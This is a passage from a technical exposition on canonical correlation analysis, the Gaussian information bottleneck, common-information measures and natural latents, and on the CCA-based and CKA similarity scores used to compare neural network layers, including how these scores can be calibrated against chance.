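Chechik and colleagues write these results using the eigenvalues λᵢ = 1 − ρᵢ², so their critical value is 1/(1 − λᵢ). Painsky and Tishby (2017), in *Gaussian Lower Bound for the Information Bottleneck Limit*, print it as 1/λᵢ. This must be an error, because the weight in the formula beside it is positive only when β exceeds 1/(1 − λᵢ). With 1/λᵢ, the weakest mode in the example would enter first, at β = 1.04, and the strongest last, at β = 5.26.

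Chechik and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a layer of two activations and a single-number target, which have one canonical correlation of about 0.22. The critical value of β is 20. At β = 15, the best summary is pure noise. At β = 100, two projections are equally good and differ only in sign, just as the sign of a canonical direction is arbitrary.

### How the gradual scheme differs from a hard cut

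A canonical truncation either keeps a mode at full precision or drops it. The bottleneck instead gives each mode a weight that rises smoothly from zero as β grows past that mode's threshold. The number of modes in use therefore jumps at each threshold, but the summary changes continuously. Chechik and colleagues describe this as a sort of "continuous rank".

*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020) restates the formulas for the best achievable information. These formulas imply that every mode in use falls short of its full information by the same amount, ½ log₂(β/(β − 1)) bits, and that a mode is unused if its full information is smaller than that. At β = 5 the shortfall is 0.161 bits, so the first mode supplies 1.037 bits instead of 1.198, the second supplies 0.161 instead of 0.322, and the third supplies nothing.

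These two contributions add up to 1.198 bits, the same amount that a hard cut at one direction gets by keeping s₁ with unlimited precision. The bottleneck needs only 2.63 bits about the layer to reach this. With one direction, no finite number of bits is enough, because the information about the target only approaches 1.198 bits as the noise vanishes. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy plot this effect for a four-mode example. A summary restricted to the first one, two or three modes follows the optimal curve until the next mode should enter, and then levels off below it.

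Binucci and colleagues point out that for a fixed number of noiseless outputs, CCA and the Gaussian bottleneck are equivalent, since rescaling an output doesn't change its information. The bottleneck's weights matter only when someone has to store or transmit the summary with limited precision.

They don't solve the earlier problem of noise in the activations. The bottleneck adds its noise after the projection, so the projection can first amplify a direction with tiny variance. If rounding or a later step disturbs the raw activations before the projection, we have to include that disturbance in the covariances we use to compute the directions.

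### Why a nonlinear summary cannot do better

The bottleneck problem minimises over every possible encoder, so it isn't obvious that the best one should be linear. Chechik and colleagues give the intuition that Gaussian variables depend on each other only linearly, and refer to a technical proof based on the entropy power inequality. This inequality sets a lower bound on the entropy of a sum of independent variables, which the sum reaches when the variables are Gaussian.

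For a single mode the argument is short. Whatever the summary Z is, the target coordinate is still ρ·s plus independent noise. Given how uncertain s remains for someone who knows Z, the inequality limits how small the uncertainty about t can be. A summary with R bits about s therefore has at most

−½ log₂(1 − ρ² + ρ²·2^(−2R))

bits about t. For ρ = 0.9, one bit about the layer's coordinate can be worth at most 0.67 bits about the target's, however cleverly we choose the bit. Adding normal noise to s reaches this limit, because s is then still normal for someone who knows Z.

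Ngampruetikorn and Schwab replaced mutual information with two other measures of dependence, based on Rényi and Jeffreys divergences, and found that each mode still enters at the same threshold, 1/ρ². The weights do change. With the Jeffreys measure at β = 5, the first weight in our example would be 2.31 instead of 4.01. But in their six-mode example, the resulting summaries were nearly as good as the optimal ones when judged by ordinary mutual information. They considered only noisy linear encoders, so they didn't show that linear summaries are the best possible for the other measures.

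### An application to image classifiers

Binucci and colleagues used this theory to shrink the input of image classifiers. They applied a Fourier transform to each image and chose the output of the network's first layer, before its nonlinearity, as the target. They then projected the transformed image onto the few leading canonical directions, estimated the target from these projections by linear regression, and ran the rest of the network on the estimate.

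This target is an exact linear function of the input, so its canonical correlations are all 1 and CCA can't rank them. Binucci and colleagues therefore added independent noise to the target. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, their method classified more accurately than PCA with the same number of outputs, without retraining the network.

They justify the Gaussian assumption by the central limit theorem, since each Fourier coefficient is a sum over many pixels. They also report that the coefficients passed a test of joint normality. But the transform is linear and invertible, so each pixel is also a weighted sum of the coefficients. If the coefficients were jointly Gaussian, every pixel would be normally distributed, but the pixels of handwritten digits are not, since most are pure black or nearly white.

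The good results have another explanation. When the added noise has the same variance in every coordinate of the target, CCA ranks the directions in the same order as reduced-rank regression. CCA therefore keeps the directions that reconstruct the first layer's output with the smallest squared error, which is a sensible goal for any distribution. The experiment supports using canonical directions in this setting, but it is weak evidence that the Gaussian theory applies to images.

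### Leaving out variables that the target does not need

With Gaussian data, we can also drop some of the original variables before running CCA. The Markov blanket of a target is a set of variables that makes the rest irrelevant, because the target is independent of the rest once the blanket is known. In a causal graph, it consists of the target's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the earlier example, h₂ belongs to the blanket of the class label, although it is uncorrelated with the label, because it is another cause of h₁.

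*Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (Javidian, 2026) considers how to predict a target from other variables when the target is observable in one environment but missing in another. It proves that in the Gaussian case, restricting X to the target's blanket loses nothing for any number of directions.

Let M stand for the blanket variables and N for all the others. Independence given the blanket means that Σ_NY = Σ_NM Σ_M⁻¹ Σ_MY, so the covariances of N with the target follow from those of M. After whitening, the cross-covariance for the full set is the one for the blanket multiplied by a matrix with orthonormal columns. This does not change the singular values, so the nonzero canonical correlations are the same. The same algebra shows that the canonical weights on N are exactly zero. With exact covariances, CCA on all the variables therefore uses only the blanket and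 does not require the causal graph.

The target in this work is a single number, so there is only one mode, and the claim about any number of directions adds little. The same algebra applies to a target with many coordinates, such as another layer.

Javidian's main illustration is harder to reconcile with the theorem. The target depends on a few stable causes, and a large block of proxies follows the same causes in the first environment but reverses sign in the second. The method explained 82% of the target's variance in the second environment when it used only the blanket, but did far worse than predicting the mean (R² = −15.89) when it used all the variables. Javidian attributes the failure to the proxies dominating the summary. But both versions include the causes, so the exact Gaussian solution puts no weight on the proxies. The failure must come from estimating the covariances or from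 some other fitting detail. Restricting the variables can therefore help in practice even though it makes no difference in theory.

### Where the argument needs Gaussianity

Much of the argument holds for any distribution with finite covariances. Whitening and the singular value decomposition still produce modes in which each sᵢ correlates only with its own tᵢ, and no k directions have larger canonical correlations than the top k. The data processing inequality, the invariance of information under invertible maps, and the fact that the blanket has all the information about the target don't depend on the distribution.

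The step from uncorrelated modes to independent modes requires joint Gaussianity. Without it, we can't add up the information mode by mode, and directions with zero correlation may still be relevant. The value of −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits for each mode also requires it, because it comes from the entropy of a normal variable. This value increases with ρ, so the modes with the largest correlations carry the most information.

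The bottleneck solution uses Gaussianity again to show that a noisy linear projection reaches the limit set by the entropy power inequality. The weights and thresholds follow from the same Gaussian entropies. In the blanket theorem, Gaussianity makes independence given the blanket equivalent to an equation between covariances. With non-Gaussian data, for instance if N were the square of M, a linear method might well need N to predict the target even though M determines N.

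X and Y need to be jointly Gaussian, not just Gaussian separately. Painsky and Tishby show that if they are only separately Gaussian, the information formula gives a lower bound, because the jointly Gaussian distribution has the largest joint entropy of any distribution with the same covariances. If the separate distributions aren't Gaussian either, the formula can also overestimate the information. For example, it gives 1.198 bits for a correlation of 0.9 with a two-class label, which can carry at most one bit.

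## What two Gaussian views share

So far we have summarised X with Y as the target. When Y is another layer, or the same layer in a network trained from a different random start, there is often no reason to favour one side. We can then treat X and Y as two views of the same inputs and summarise what they share. CCA treats X and Y alike, but it produces two summaries, the s's computed from X and the t's computed from Y, which differ whenever a canonical correlation is below 1. We want to know whether there is a single shared variable behind them, how many bits it contains, and how much of it we can recover from one view.

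### How small the shared part can be

A simulation from 2021 suggests that two distant parts of a large system may share very little information. It used 50,000 Gaussian variables at points in a plane, with arrows only between neighbouring points. Each variable was a weighted sum of the variables with arrows leading into it, plus independent noise. The cross-covariance matrix between two distant neighbourhoods, one with 109 variables and the other with 129, had at most seven singular values distinguishable from zero, and probably only three. If there are only three, three weighted sums of the first neighbourhood's variables carry all its information about the second.

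A third neighbourhood gave a similar count, and two of the summary directions in the first neighbourhood were nearly the same as before (correlation about 0.996). The summary therefore depended little on which distant place it was meant to predict.

The variables on a neighbourhood's edge form a Markov blanket for everything outside it, but that alone does not explain why the summaries are small. As the neighbourhood grew, the number of edge variables also grew, while the number of summary directions stayed flat.

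The simulation used the cross-covariance without whitening. Whitening is invertible and can't change the rank of this matrix, so the number of nonzero singular values is still the number of canonical modes. But they are ordered by covariance rather than correlation, as in partial least squares. The cutoff for rounding error also depended on covariance, so a direction with tiny variance and a strong correlation could have fallen below it. A direction that varies a lot within the first neighbourhood also tends to have a large covariance with every other neighbourhood, which could account for some of the agreement between the two summaries. CCA on the same variables would have ruled out this explanation.

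The layout of the graph also mattered. In random graphs where most variables are only a few links apart, the summaries needed 10 or 12 directions, and those directions matched less reliably.

### Two conditions for a shared variable

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proposes two conditions for a latent, or unobserved variable, to count as what several views share. Mediation requires the views to be independent given the latent, and redundancy requires each view to determine the latent on its own. A natural latent satisfies both. For example, if X and Y are the molecular states of two separated portions of a gas at thermal equilibrium, the temperature is a natural latent because either portion reveals it and the two have nothing else in common.

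Wentworth and Lorell study translation between agents, such as humans and AI systems, that make the same predictions with different internal concepts. Suppose Alice and Bob each explain the dependence between X and Y with their own latent. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be certain her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever mediator he uses, exactly when hers is natural. If X and Y each determine her latent, both contain that information, so any mediator must contain it too. Conversely, Bob could use either X or Y as his latent, since each trivially mediates between the two. Her latent must therefore be a function of each.

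A variable can meet one of the two conditions, mediation and redundancy, without meeting the other. One of their examples is a coin with unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The bias is a mediator, because the batches are independent given the bias, but it isn't fully redundant, because neither batch determines it exactly. The majority outcome is almost redundant, because both batches usually agree on it, but it is a poor mediator, because it doesn't explain why the two counts of heads are so close.

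Information theorists had already defined a quantity for each condition. In 1973 Gács and Körner defined the largest entropy of any variable that can be computed exactly from X alone and also from Y alone. In 1975 Wyner defined the smallest I(X,Y;L), the number of bits a latent L has about the two views together, among all latents that make the views conditionally independent. Both quantities are called common information, and the mutual information lies between them, as Karakasis and Saad explain. For variables with finitely many values, all three are equal only when X and Y both contain some variable V and are independent given V, which makes V a natural latent.

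If X is a fair bit and Y is an exact copy, the mutual information, Wyner's common information and the Gács–Körner common information are all one bit. If Y instead differs from X in 1% of cases, the mutual information is still 0.919 bits and Wyner's common information is 0.990 bits, but the Gács–Körner common information is zero. Every combination of values can now occur, so a function of X that always equals a function of Y has to be constant.

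### Why noisy Gaussian views have no exact natural latent

The Gács–Körner common information is also zero for jointly Gaussian views whenever ρ₁ is below 1, however large the mutual information is. If a non-constant function of X always equalled a function of Y, their correlation would be 1, but no pair of functions of jointly Gaussian views, linear or not, has a correlation above ρ₁. Conversely, Karakasis and Saad point out that a canonical correlation of exactly 1 proves that a common part exists.

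Relaxing the requirement that each view determine the latent L exactly doesn't help. If we allow L to be partly random, and require only that Y adds no information about L once we know X, and vice versa, then the probability of any value of L given both views is a function of X alone and also a function of Y alone. We have just seen that such a function is constant, so L is independent of both views.

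Any informative latent must therefore have some error. Three quantities measure it: I(X;Y|L), the dependence that L leaves unexplained; I(L;Y|X), the part of L that X misses and Y would supply; and I(L;X|Y), the part that Y misses. Expanding the mutual informations gives an identity that holds for any distribution:

I(L;Y|X) + I(L;X|Y) = I(X,Y;L) + I(X;Y|L) − I(X;Y).

The last term doesn't depend on L, so if we fix how much dependence L may leave unexplained, minimising the total that the views miss is the same as minimising the number of bits in L. The approximate natural latent with the smallest total is therefore the solution to Wyner's problem, or to a relaxed version that allows some unexplained dependence.

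For a single Gaussian pair with correlation ρ, the smallest exact mediator is a normal variable L with variance 1 such that

X = √ρ·L + √(1 − ρ)·N₁  and  Y = √ρ·L + √(1 − ρ)·N₂,

where N₁ and N₂ are independent normal noises with variance 1. It has ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)] bits about the two views together. At ρ = 0.9 the views share 1.198 bits, but the mediator has 2.124. Either view alone has 1.661 bits about it, so 0.463 bits per view cannot be recovered from that view alone. A larger mediator would only increase the total.

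In general, each view misses ½ log₂(1 + ρ) bits. This rises towards half a bit as ρ approaches 1, but drops to zero at ρ = 1, because L can then be X itself. The coin example shows where the half bit comes from. A long first batch of flips gives an estimate of the bias. A second batch of the same length halves the variance of that estimate, which adds half a bit of information however long the batches are.

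Adding views makes the mediator larger. Karakasis and Saad give the formula for K Gaussian views when every pair has the same correlation ρ, ½ log₂[1 + Kρ/(1 − ρ)]. At ρ = 0.9, the smallest exact mediator has 2.124 bits for two views and 3.254 bits for ten, although each view alone still gives only 1.661 bits about it. The Gács–Körner quantity can only shrink or stay the same as we add views, because what it measures must be computable from every view. A search for what many networks share could therefore give opposite results depending on which definition it uses.

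### What tolerating some error buys

Sula and Gastpar (2019), in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case*, solved the relaxed problem for Gaussian views. Suppose L may leave a correlation r between X and Y, so that −½ log₂(1 − r²) bits of dependence remain unexplained. The smallest such latent has

½ log₂[(1 + ρ)(1 − r) / ((1 − ρ)(1 + r))]

bits. Their proof compares all possible latents, including nonlinear and non-Gaussian ones, and shows that a Gaussian latent is among the best. By the identity above, each view then misses ½ log₂[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)] bits.

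Allowing some residual correlation r between the views helps most at first. At ρ = 0.9, raising r from 0 to 0.3 leaves only 0.068 bits unexplained, yet it reduces the information about the latent missing from each view from 0.463 to 0.274 bits. But all three errors can't be small together. They are equal when r = ρ/(1 + ρ), which at ρ = 0.9 gives 0.183 bits each. Every other latent has at least one error of that size or larger, so two views with a correlation of 0.9 have no shared variable that is natural to within a tenth of a bit. An empty latent also fails because it leaves all 1.198 bits unexplained.

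### Several modes and one residual correlation

When the views are vectors, the canonical modes are independent pairs, and Sula and Gastpar prove that the best latent can treat each pair separately. They set a single limit r on the correlation left unexplained in each mode. The latent reduces the correlation of every mode above r to exactly r and omits the weaker modes.

We use the same r across modes because allowing slightly more unexplained dependence in a mode with residual correlation r shrinks the latent by 1/r times that amount. Suppose two modes had residual correlations of 0.3 and 0.6. Allowing more unexplained dependence would shrink the latent at a rate of 3.3 bits per bit in the first mode and only 1.7 in the second, so we could make the latent smaller by allowing more in the first and less in the second. This remains true until the residual correlations are equal. A mode whose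 correlation is already below r takes up no bits in the latent, so allowing more unexplained dependence there would save nothing.

If I(ρ) stands for −½ log₂(1 − ρ²), the total left unexplained is the sum over modes of the smaller of I(r) and I(ρᵢ). For the earlier example, with canonical correlations 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the rule gives these values:

| Residual correlation r | Modes in use | Bits in the latent | Bits left unexplained | Bits each view misses |
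|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.416 | 0 | 0.934 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.539 | 0.444 | 0.217 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.080 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 1.549 | 0 |

At r = 0.5, the two stronger modes each leave 0.208 bits unexplained, and the omitted third mode leaves all of its 0.029 bits unexplained. At r = 0.7, the first mode leaves 0.486 bits unexplained, and the other two leave all of theirs. The exact mediator in the first row has more than twice as many bits as the views share, so allowing a modest tolerance makes the latent much smaller.

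### From the shared variable back to a truncation

The latent in these results depends on both views, but a summary of a layer must be a function of that layer alone. *Common Information Components Analysis* (Gastpar and Sula, 2020) introduces a method of the same name that produces such summaries. We choose how much dependence to leave unexplained, find the smallest latent that meets this limit, and then estimate the latent from each view separately, for example by its average value given that view.

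For Gaussian views, they prove that the result is CCA. The estimates from X are its projections on the top k canonical directions, up to scale, and the same holds for Y. The tolerance determines k: in the example, we keep three directions if we tolerate less than 0.088 bits of unexplained dependence, two up to 0.673 bits, one up to 1.549 bits, and none beyond that. This result gives canonical truncation a second justification, which treats the two views equally. It also gives a principled way to set k, although we still have to choose the tolerance.

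The truncation and the latent behind it are still different summaries. Keeping only s₁, the first canonical projection of X, leaves 0.351 bits unexplained, which is less than the two-mode latent leaves at r = 0.5. But s₁ is a real number with unlimited precision, and its correlation with Y's prediction of it is only 0.9, so infinitely many of its bits are missing from Y. The latent avoids this by adding noise to each mode. The squared correlation between its i-th coordinate and sᵢ is (ρᵢ − r)/(1 − r), which at r = 0.5 is 0.8 in the first mode and only 0.2 in the second. A hard cut at two directions would keep s₁ and s₂ with equal precision.

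The Gaussian information bottleneck also blurs each mode. When its trade-off parameter β is 1/r², it uses the same modes as the shared latent and leaves the same amount of dependence unexplained in each. However, the bottleneck computes its summary from X alone. At β = 4, which corresponds to r = 0.5, its summary has 2.216 bits about X, 1.111 of which are missing from Y. The shared latent has only 1.539 bits, 0.217 of which are missing from each view.

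If Y is a target and nobody needs to recover the summary from it, information in the summary that is missing from Y is harmless, and the bottleneck or a plain truncation is the right tool. If we want to describe what two networks both represent, that extra information is a defect because it describes only the first network.

Gastpar and Sula's method also applies to non-Gaussian data, where its results can differ sharply from those of CCA. They give an example with two noisy copies, A and A′, of the same random bit. One view contains an independent random bit B and the exclusive-or of A and B, which is 1 when the two bits differ. The other view contains another independent random bit B′ and the exclusive-or of A′ and B′. Any two of the four observed bits are independent, so every canonical correlation is zero. When no unexplained dependence is allowed, their method reduces the first view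 to A and the second to A′, the bits that account for all the dependence between the views.

But the method requires knowing the full joint distribution of the two views and solving an optimisation problem that is hard in general. When Gastpar and Sula wrote, nobody had solved the relaxed problem even for a single pair of noisy bits. For two layers with thousands of activations, their result is more useful for interpreting CCA than for replacing it.

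### A prediction about learned representations

A 2026 analysis of Gaussian natural latents connected Wentworth and Lorell's conditions to these theorems. The rule of a common residual correlation follows from Sula and Gastpar's result and the identity between the errors alone. The analysis also predicts that, if correlations between views decay with distance, a shared concept will lose its components abruptly, one at a time, as observers move apart, instead of gradually blurring.

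This prediction goes beyond the theorem because it relies on the empirical assumption that correlations decay, which the 2021 simulation supports only for one kind of artificial system. The transition is also less abrupt than the description suggests. The number of modes in use jumps, but a mode fades before it disappears. In the example, the second mode has a correlation of 0.6 and is still in use at r = 0.59, but the squared correlation between the latent and the view in that mode is only 0.024. In an experiment with realistic noise, a component would probably blur and then become undetectable.

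According to the same analysis, a deterministic latent can always replace a random one for Gaussian views, with errors at most proportional to those of the random latent. The proof is left to later work, so this claim has less support than the residual-correlation rule.

The analysis includes a suggestion to test the prediction on representations learned by neural networks, but no results from such a test. The test would need a network that learns its own summary of two views under a known limit on the summary's size. If the rule describes what such a network learns, the correlations left between the views after accounting for the summary should be about equal across the strong modes and unchanged in the weak ones. Applying the formula to canonical correlations between two layers would not test the prediction, because the formula would produce the predicted pattern whatever the networks had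 learned.

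## Estimating canonical correlations from a finite set of activations

All the results so far assume we know the covariances of the layer and the target. In practice, we run the network on n inputs and estimate the covariances from its activations. These estimates contain errors. CCA chooses the weighted sums of each side that have the highest estimated correlation, so it favours pairs whose correlation is inflated by the errors. When the layer is wide and n is modest, CCA finds strong correlations even between unrelated variables.

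### How noise produces correlation

The canonical correlations are the cosines of the angles between two subspaces, one for the layer and one for the target. If the layer has p neurons and the target has q coordinates, with p at most q, the subspaces have p and q dimensions. Centring the data confines both subspaces to a space of n − 1 dimensions.

If the layer and the target are independent and Gaussian, the target's subspace has a random orientation relative to the layer's. The n − 1 squared coordinates of a unit vector add up to 1, and projecting the vector onto a random q-dimensional subspace keeps q of them, so the squared length of the projection is q/(n − 1) on average. The mean squared canonical correlation is the average of this squared length over p perpendicular unit vectors that span the layer's subspace, so its expected value is also q/(n − 1). For 500 neurons, 500 target coordinates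 and 1,001 inputs, the expected value is 0.5.

The result also holds for non-Gaussian data if we shuffle the rows of Y to make the layer and the target unrelated. The mean squared correlation, averaged over all possible shuffles, is then exactly q/(n − 1), because all centred directions are equivalent under this average.

Random matrix theory describes how the correlations spread around this average. When p = q and c = q/(n − 1) is at most one half, the largest squared correlation is close to 4c(1 − c). In the example with 1,001 inputs, the largest correlation is therefore close to 1. With 10,001 inputs, the mean squared correlation falls to 0.05, but the largest correlation is still about 0.44. We would need about 200,000 inputs to bring it below 0.1. If we put the 500 correlations from 10,001 inputs into the Gaussian information formula, we get about 19 bits of mutual information, even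 though the two variables are independent.

With fewer inputs, some of the canonical correlations are exactly 1, whatever the data are. For example, with 750 inputs, the centred activations lie in a 749-dimensional space. Two 500-dimensional subspaces of that space share at least 500 + 500 − 749 = 251 dimensions, so at least 251 correlations are 1. With 501 inputs or fewer, all the correlations are 1. A correlation of 1 proves that two views have a common part only if it holds across the whole population of inputs.

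Sampling error also affects the directions, even when the layer and the target are related. According to *Canonical Correlation Neural Networks* (Cavallo, Chepuri and colleagues, 2026), the error depends on the gaps between the canonical correlations and on the inverses of the covariance matrices. If two modes have nearly equal correlations, a small error in the whitened cross-covariance is enough to mix their directions. The inverses matter because whitening divides by standard deviations, which magnifies errors along directions in which the data barely vary.

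### Three remedies that distrust small variances

CCA ignores scale, so chance correlation is no more likely along a direction with variance 0.01 than along one with variance 100. The three common remedies still reduce the influence of low-variance directions. Removing any direction lowers q/(n − 1), and ranking directions by variance doesn't require the target. Rounding and other small disturbances also affect low-variance directions the most, though these directions can still carry a real signal.

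The earlier example of two activations shows how each remedy affects such a signal. Activation x₁ has variance 100 and correlation 0.5 with its target coordinate, and x₂ has variance 1 and correlation 0.707.

**Ridge-regularised CCA** adds a constant κ to every diagonal entry of Σ_X, usually does the same for Σ_Y with its own constant, and then proceeds as before. Whitening divides a principal component of variance λ by √(λ + κ) instead of √λ, which leaves it with variance λ/(λ + κ). A component with variance 100κ is barely affected, since its whitened variance is about 0.99. One with variance κ/100 is left with about 0.01 and is unlikely to contribute to a leading mode.

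Adding κ to the diagonal of Σ_X has the same effect as adding independent noise of variance κ to every activation. In the earlier example, noise of variance 2 lowered the two correlations to 0.495 and 0.408, so ridge-regularised CCA with κ = 2 also ranks x₁ first. The order changes at κ ≈ 1.02. Ridge regularisation therefore suits cases where variations smaller than about √κ are unreadable or unreliable. If both ridge constants grow very large, the method becomes partial least squares. A sensible way to choose κ is to try several values and keep the one whose directions correlate best on held-out inputs.

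**Singular vector CCA** (SVCCA) removes the small components entirely. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced it to compare layers within and between networks:

1. Find the principal components of each layer.
2. In each layer, keep the leading components that together account for 99% of the variance.
3. Run CCA on the components that remain.
4. Average the canonical correlations to get a similarity score.

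They justify dropping low-variance directions by arguing that many of these directions in neural networks are primarily noise, and that CCA alone does not measure how important a direction was to the original layer. In the example, x₁ accounts for 100/101 of the layer's variance, just over 99%, so SVCCA drops x₂. If the data are Gaussian, this keeps 0.21 bits of information about the target and discards 0.5. SVCCA also depends on how each activation is scaled. If we halve the scale of x₁, its share of the variance falls to about 96% and SVCCA keeps x₂.

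The number of components that remain depends on the layer. If a few directions hold most of the variance, truncation reduces thousands of dimensions to a handful and removes most of the chance correlation. If the variance falls off slowly, hundreds of components may remain, and the sampling problem persists.

The number of dimensions in a convolutional layer is ambiguous because the layer computes the same features, called channels, at every position in an image. Suppose a layer has 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid and we have 10,000 images. To compare the same layer at different times or in different networks, Raghu and colleagues treat each position as a separate sample, which gives 64 dimensions and about 10 million samples, although positions in the same image are far from independent. To compare different layers, they treat each position as a separate set of neurons, which gives 65,536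 dimensions and only 10,000 samples. They make this case manageable by applying a Fourier transform to each channel. If the data include every shifted copy of each image and the layers wrap around at the edges, different frequencies are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix splits into 1,024 blocks of 64 by 64, which are much easier to estimate.

**Projection-weighted CCA** (PWCCA) keeps every direction but changes the average. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, object that a plain average treats all modes as equally important, although networks do not rely on all the dimensions of a layer. They give mode i a weight proportional to

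αᵢ = Σⱼ |⟨hᵢ, zⱼ⟩|,

where hᵢ lists the layer's projections in that mode over the n inputs, and zⱼ lists the activations of neuron j. The score is the weighted average of the canonical correlations. In the example, x₁ gets ten times the weight of x₂, and the score is 0.52 instead of the plain average of 0.60.

In a toy test, Morcos and colleagues compared two artificial representations that shared some signal dimensions but had separate noise dimensions. As the share of noise dimensions grew, the plain average fell quickly, SVCCA fell less, and PWCCA hardly changed. PWCCA's weighting is based on the assumption that variance reflects importance, so it can give a high score to two layers that agree only in the directions with the most variance.

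PWCCA does nothing to correct the correlations themselves. With 750 inputs, the 251 perfect correlations from the earlier example would all enter the average.

The formula for the weights also varies between papers. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) and *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) both print the sum of the absolute values of hᵢ itself. But CCA scales every projection to variance 1, so this sum depends on the shape of the projection's distribution and not on the projection's share of the layer's variance. For normally distributed projections, the weights would be about equal, and the score would be close to the plain average that PWCCA was meant to replace.

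### What SVCCA and PWCCA found

Raghu and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared each layer during training with the finished network. The layers nearest the input reached their final form first, and most of the later ones followed in order. Based on this, they tried a training method that stops updating the layers one after another, starting from the input. The method saved computation and seemed to improve accuracy on new images. This supports the finding, since freezing layers that still needed much training should have lowered accuracy.

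Morcos and colleagues found the same order in recurrent networks, which process text one piece at a time. They also found that many canonical correlations between a layer and its final state were still changing well after the network's performance levelled off.

To see which parts of the layer were changing, Morcos and colleagues ran CCA between the layer early in training and the same layer halfway through. They followed the 100 directions with the largest correlations and the 100 with the smallest through the rest of training. The most correlated directions remained stable, while the least correlated soon became uncorrelated with their earlier form. Morcos and colleagues conclude that the stable directions are signal and the unstable ones probably noise. The experiment shows that performance can stay level while the unstable directions change, but not that the network could do without them,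 because a network might change how it encodes information without losing it.

Another experiment compared networks that had learned the true labels of CIFAR-10 with networks that had memorised randomly permuted labels. All the networks had similar early layers. In the later layers, the networks trained on true labels resembled one another more than the memorising networks did, and the memorising networks were no more similar to one another than to the networks trained on true labels. At the output, the networks within each group agreed closely on the training images, but only those trained on true labels also agreed closely on test images. The measured similarity therefore depended on the choice of images.

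Morcos and colleagues also report that wider networks learn more similar representations. Chance correlation grows with width too, so we need to compare these networks with unrelated networks of the same widths before we can attribute the similarity to learning.

### The case against invariant similarity scores

Kornblith and colleagues' theorem that invariant similarity scores fail on wide layers has a short proof. Suppose two layers, X and Y, each have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, n, and that both tables have rank n. We can add rows to each table to make square, invertible matrices X⁺ and Y⁺. Then A = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺ is invertible and XA = Y. A score that is unaffected by multiplication by A therefore rates X and Y as equally similar to any third representation, even if X came from a trained network and Y from a random number generator.

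The theorem does not apply to SVCCA when it removes enough components, and it does not apply to ridge-regularised CCA because κ makes scale matter. Plain CCA has problems well before the layer is as wide as the sample, because some correlations must equal 1 as soon as p + q exceeds n − 1.

Kornblith and colleagues also tested the scores on ten convolutional networks of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. The table shows how often each score picked that layer.

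| Similarity score | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% |
| SVCCA, mean squared correlation | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |

Guessing would be right about one time in ten, so most of the CCA-based scores did no better than chance. Other variance thresholds for SVCCA did not help. The mean canonical correlation did much worse than chance, which suggests a systematic error. One likely cause is that the layers of these networks differ in width. A wider candidate layer gives CCA more ways to fit the same data, so it can score higher than a narrower layer that is the true match.

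The same paper's results on transformers fit this explanation. All the layers in that test had the same width, and every score did better than chance, with the mean squared canonical correlation slightly ahead of most of the others. The poor results on convolutional networks are therefore a strong reason not to compare raw CCA scores across widths, but they don't show that canonical correlations contain no information about which layers correspond.

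### Centred kernel alignment

The winning score was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues propose as a replacement. In its linear form, for centred tables X and Y, it is

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The top is, up to a constant, the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other. It also equals the sum of products of corresponding entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, the tables of dot products between inputs. CKA is therefore high when pairs of inputs that are similar in one layer are also similar in the other.

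CKA is closely related to CCA. If uᵢ and vⱼ are the principal components of the two layers, scaled to length 1, the mean squared canonical correlation is the sum of ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² over all i and j, divided by p. CKA uses the same sum but multiplies each term by the variances of the two components before normalising. Rotating the neurons or scaling them all equally leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction changes it.

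This weighting helps when networks share mainly their largest components, as the CIFAR-10 networks did. Kornblith and colleagues found that in the 64-neuron layer just before the output, two networks shared about ten dimensions, the same as the number of classes. Wu and colleagues compared 35 vision models and found that linear CKA separated model families well, with the average similarity within a family exceeding the average between families by 3.91 standard deviations.

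The same weighting makes CKA a poor guide to what a summary should keep. In the example with x₁ and x₂, CKA is about 0.249, and removing all dependence between x₂ and the target would lower it only to 0.248, even though x₂ is the more informative activation. CKA also gives a single number and no directions. Partial least squares gives the directions that match CKA's numerator, but it would keep x₁.

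### Calibrating scores against chance

Chance similarity also inflates CKA. For two independent Gaussian layers with d neurons each and equal variance in all directions, linear CKA is about d/(n + d) on average, where n is the number of inputs. That is about a third for 500 neurons and 1,001 inputs, and close to 0.9 when there are eight times as many neurons as inputs. The value is lower when a few directions dominate the variance. Gröger and colleagues also prove that the inflation persists when layers share a real signal. In their Gaussian model, the estimated CKA approaches 1 as the width grows and the number of inputs stays fixed, however weak the true similarity is.

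CCA-based scores behave differently on independent data. In simulations by Gröger and colleagues, the mean canonical correlation peaked when the width was close to the number of inputs. It then fell because the average included more and more modes with no correlation. PWCCA rose towards its maximum, while SVCCA changed little with width because it first reduced each layer to a small, fixed number of dimensions.

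Gröger and colleagues correct any such score by comparing it with its values on shuffled data:

1. Compute the score s for the real pairing of X and Y.
2. Shuffle the rows of Y, so that its activations no longer belong to the same inputs as those of X, and compute the score again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Pool the real score with the shuffled ones and find the threshold τ below which 95% of them lie.
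4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ) if it is positive, and zero otherwise.

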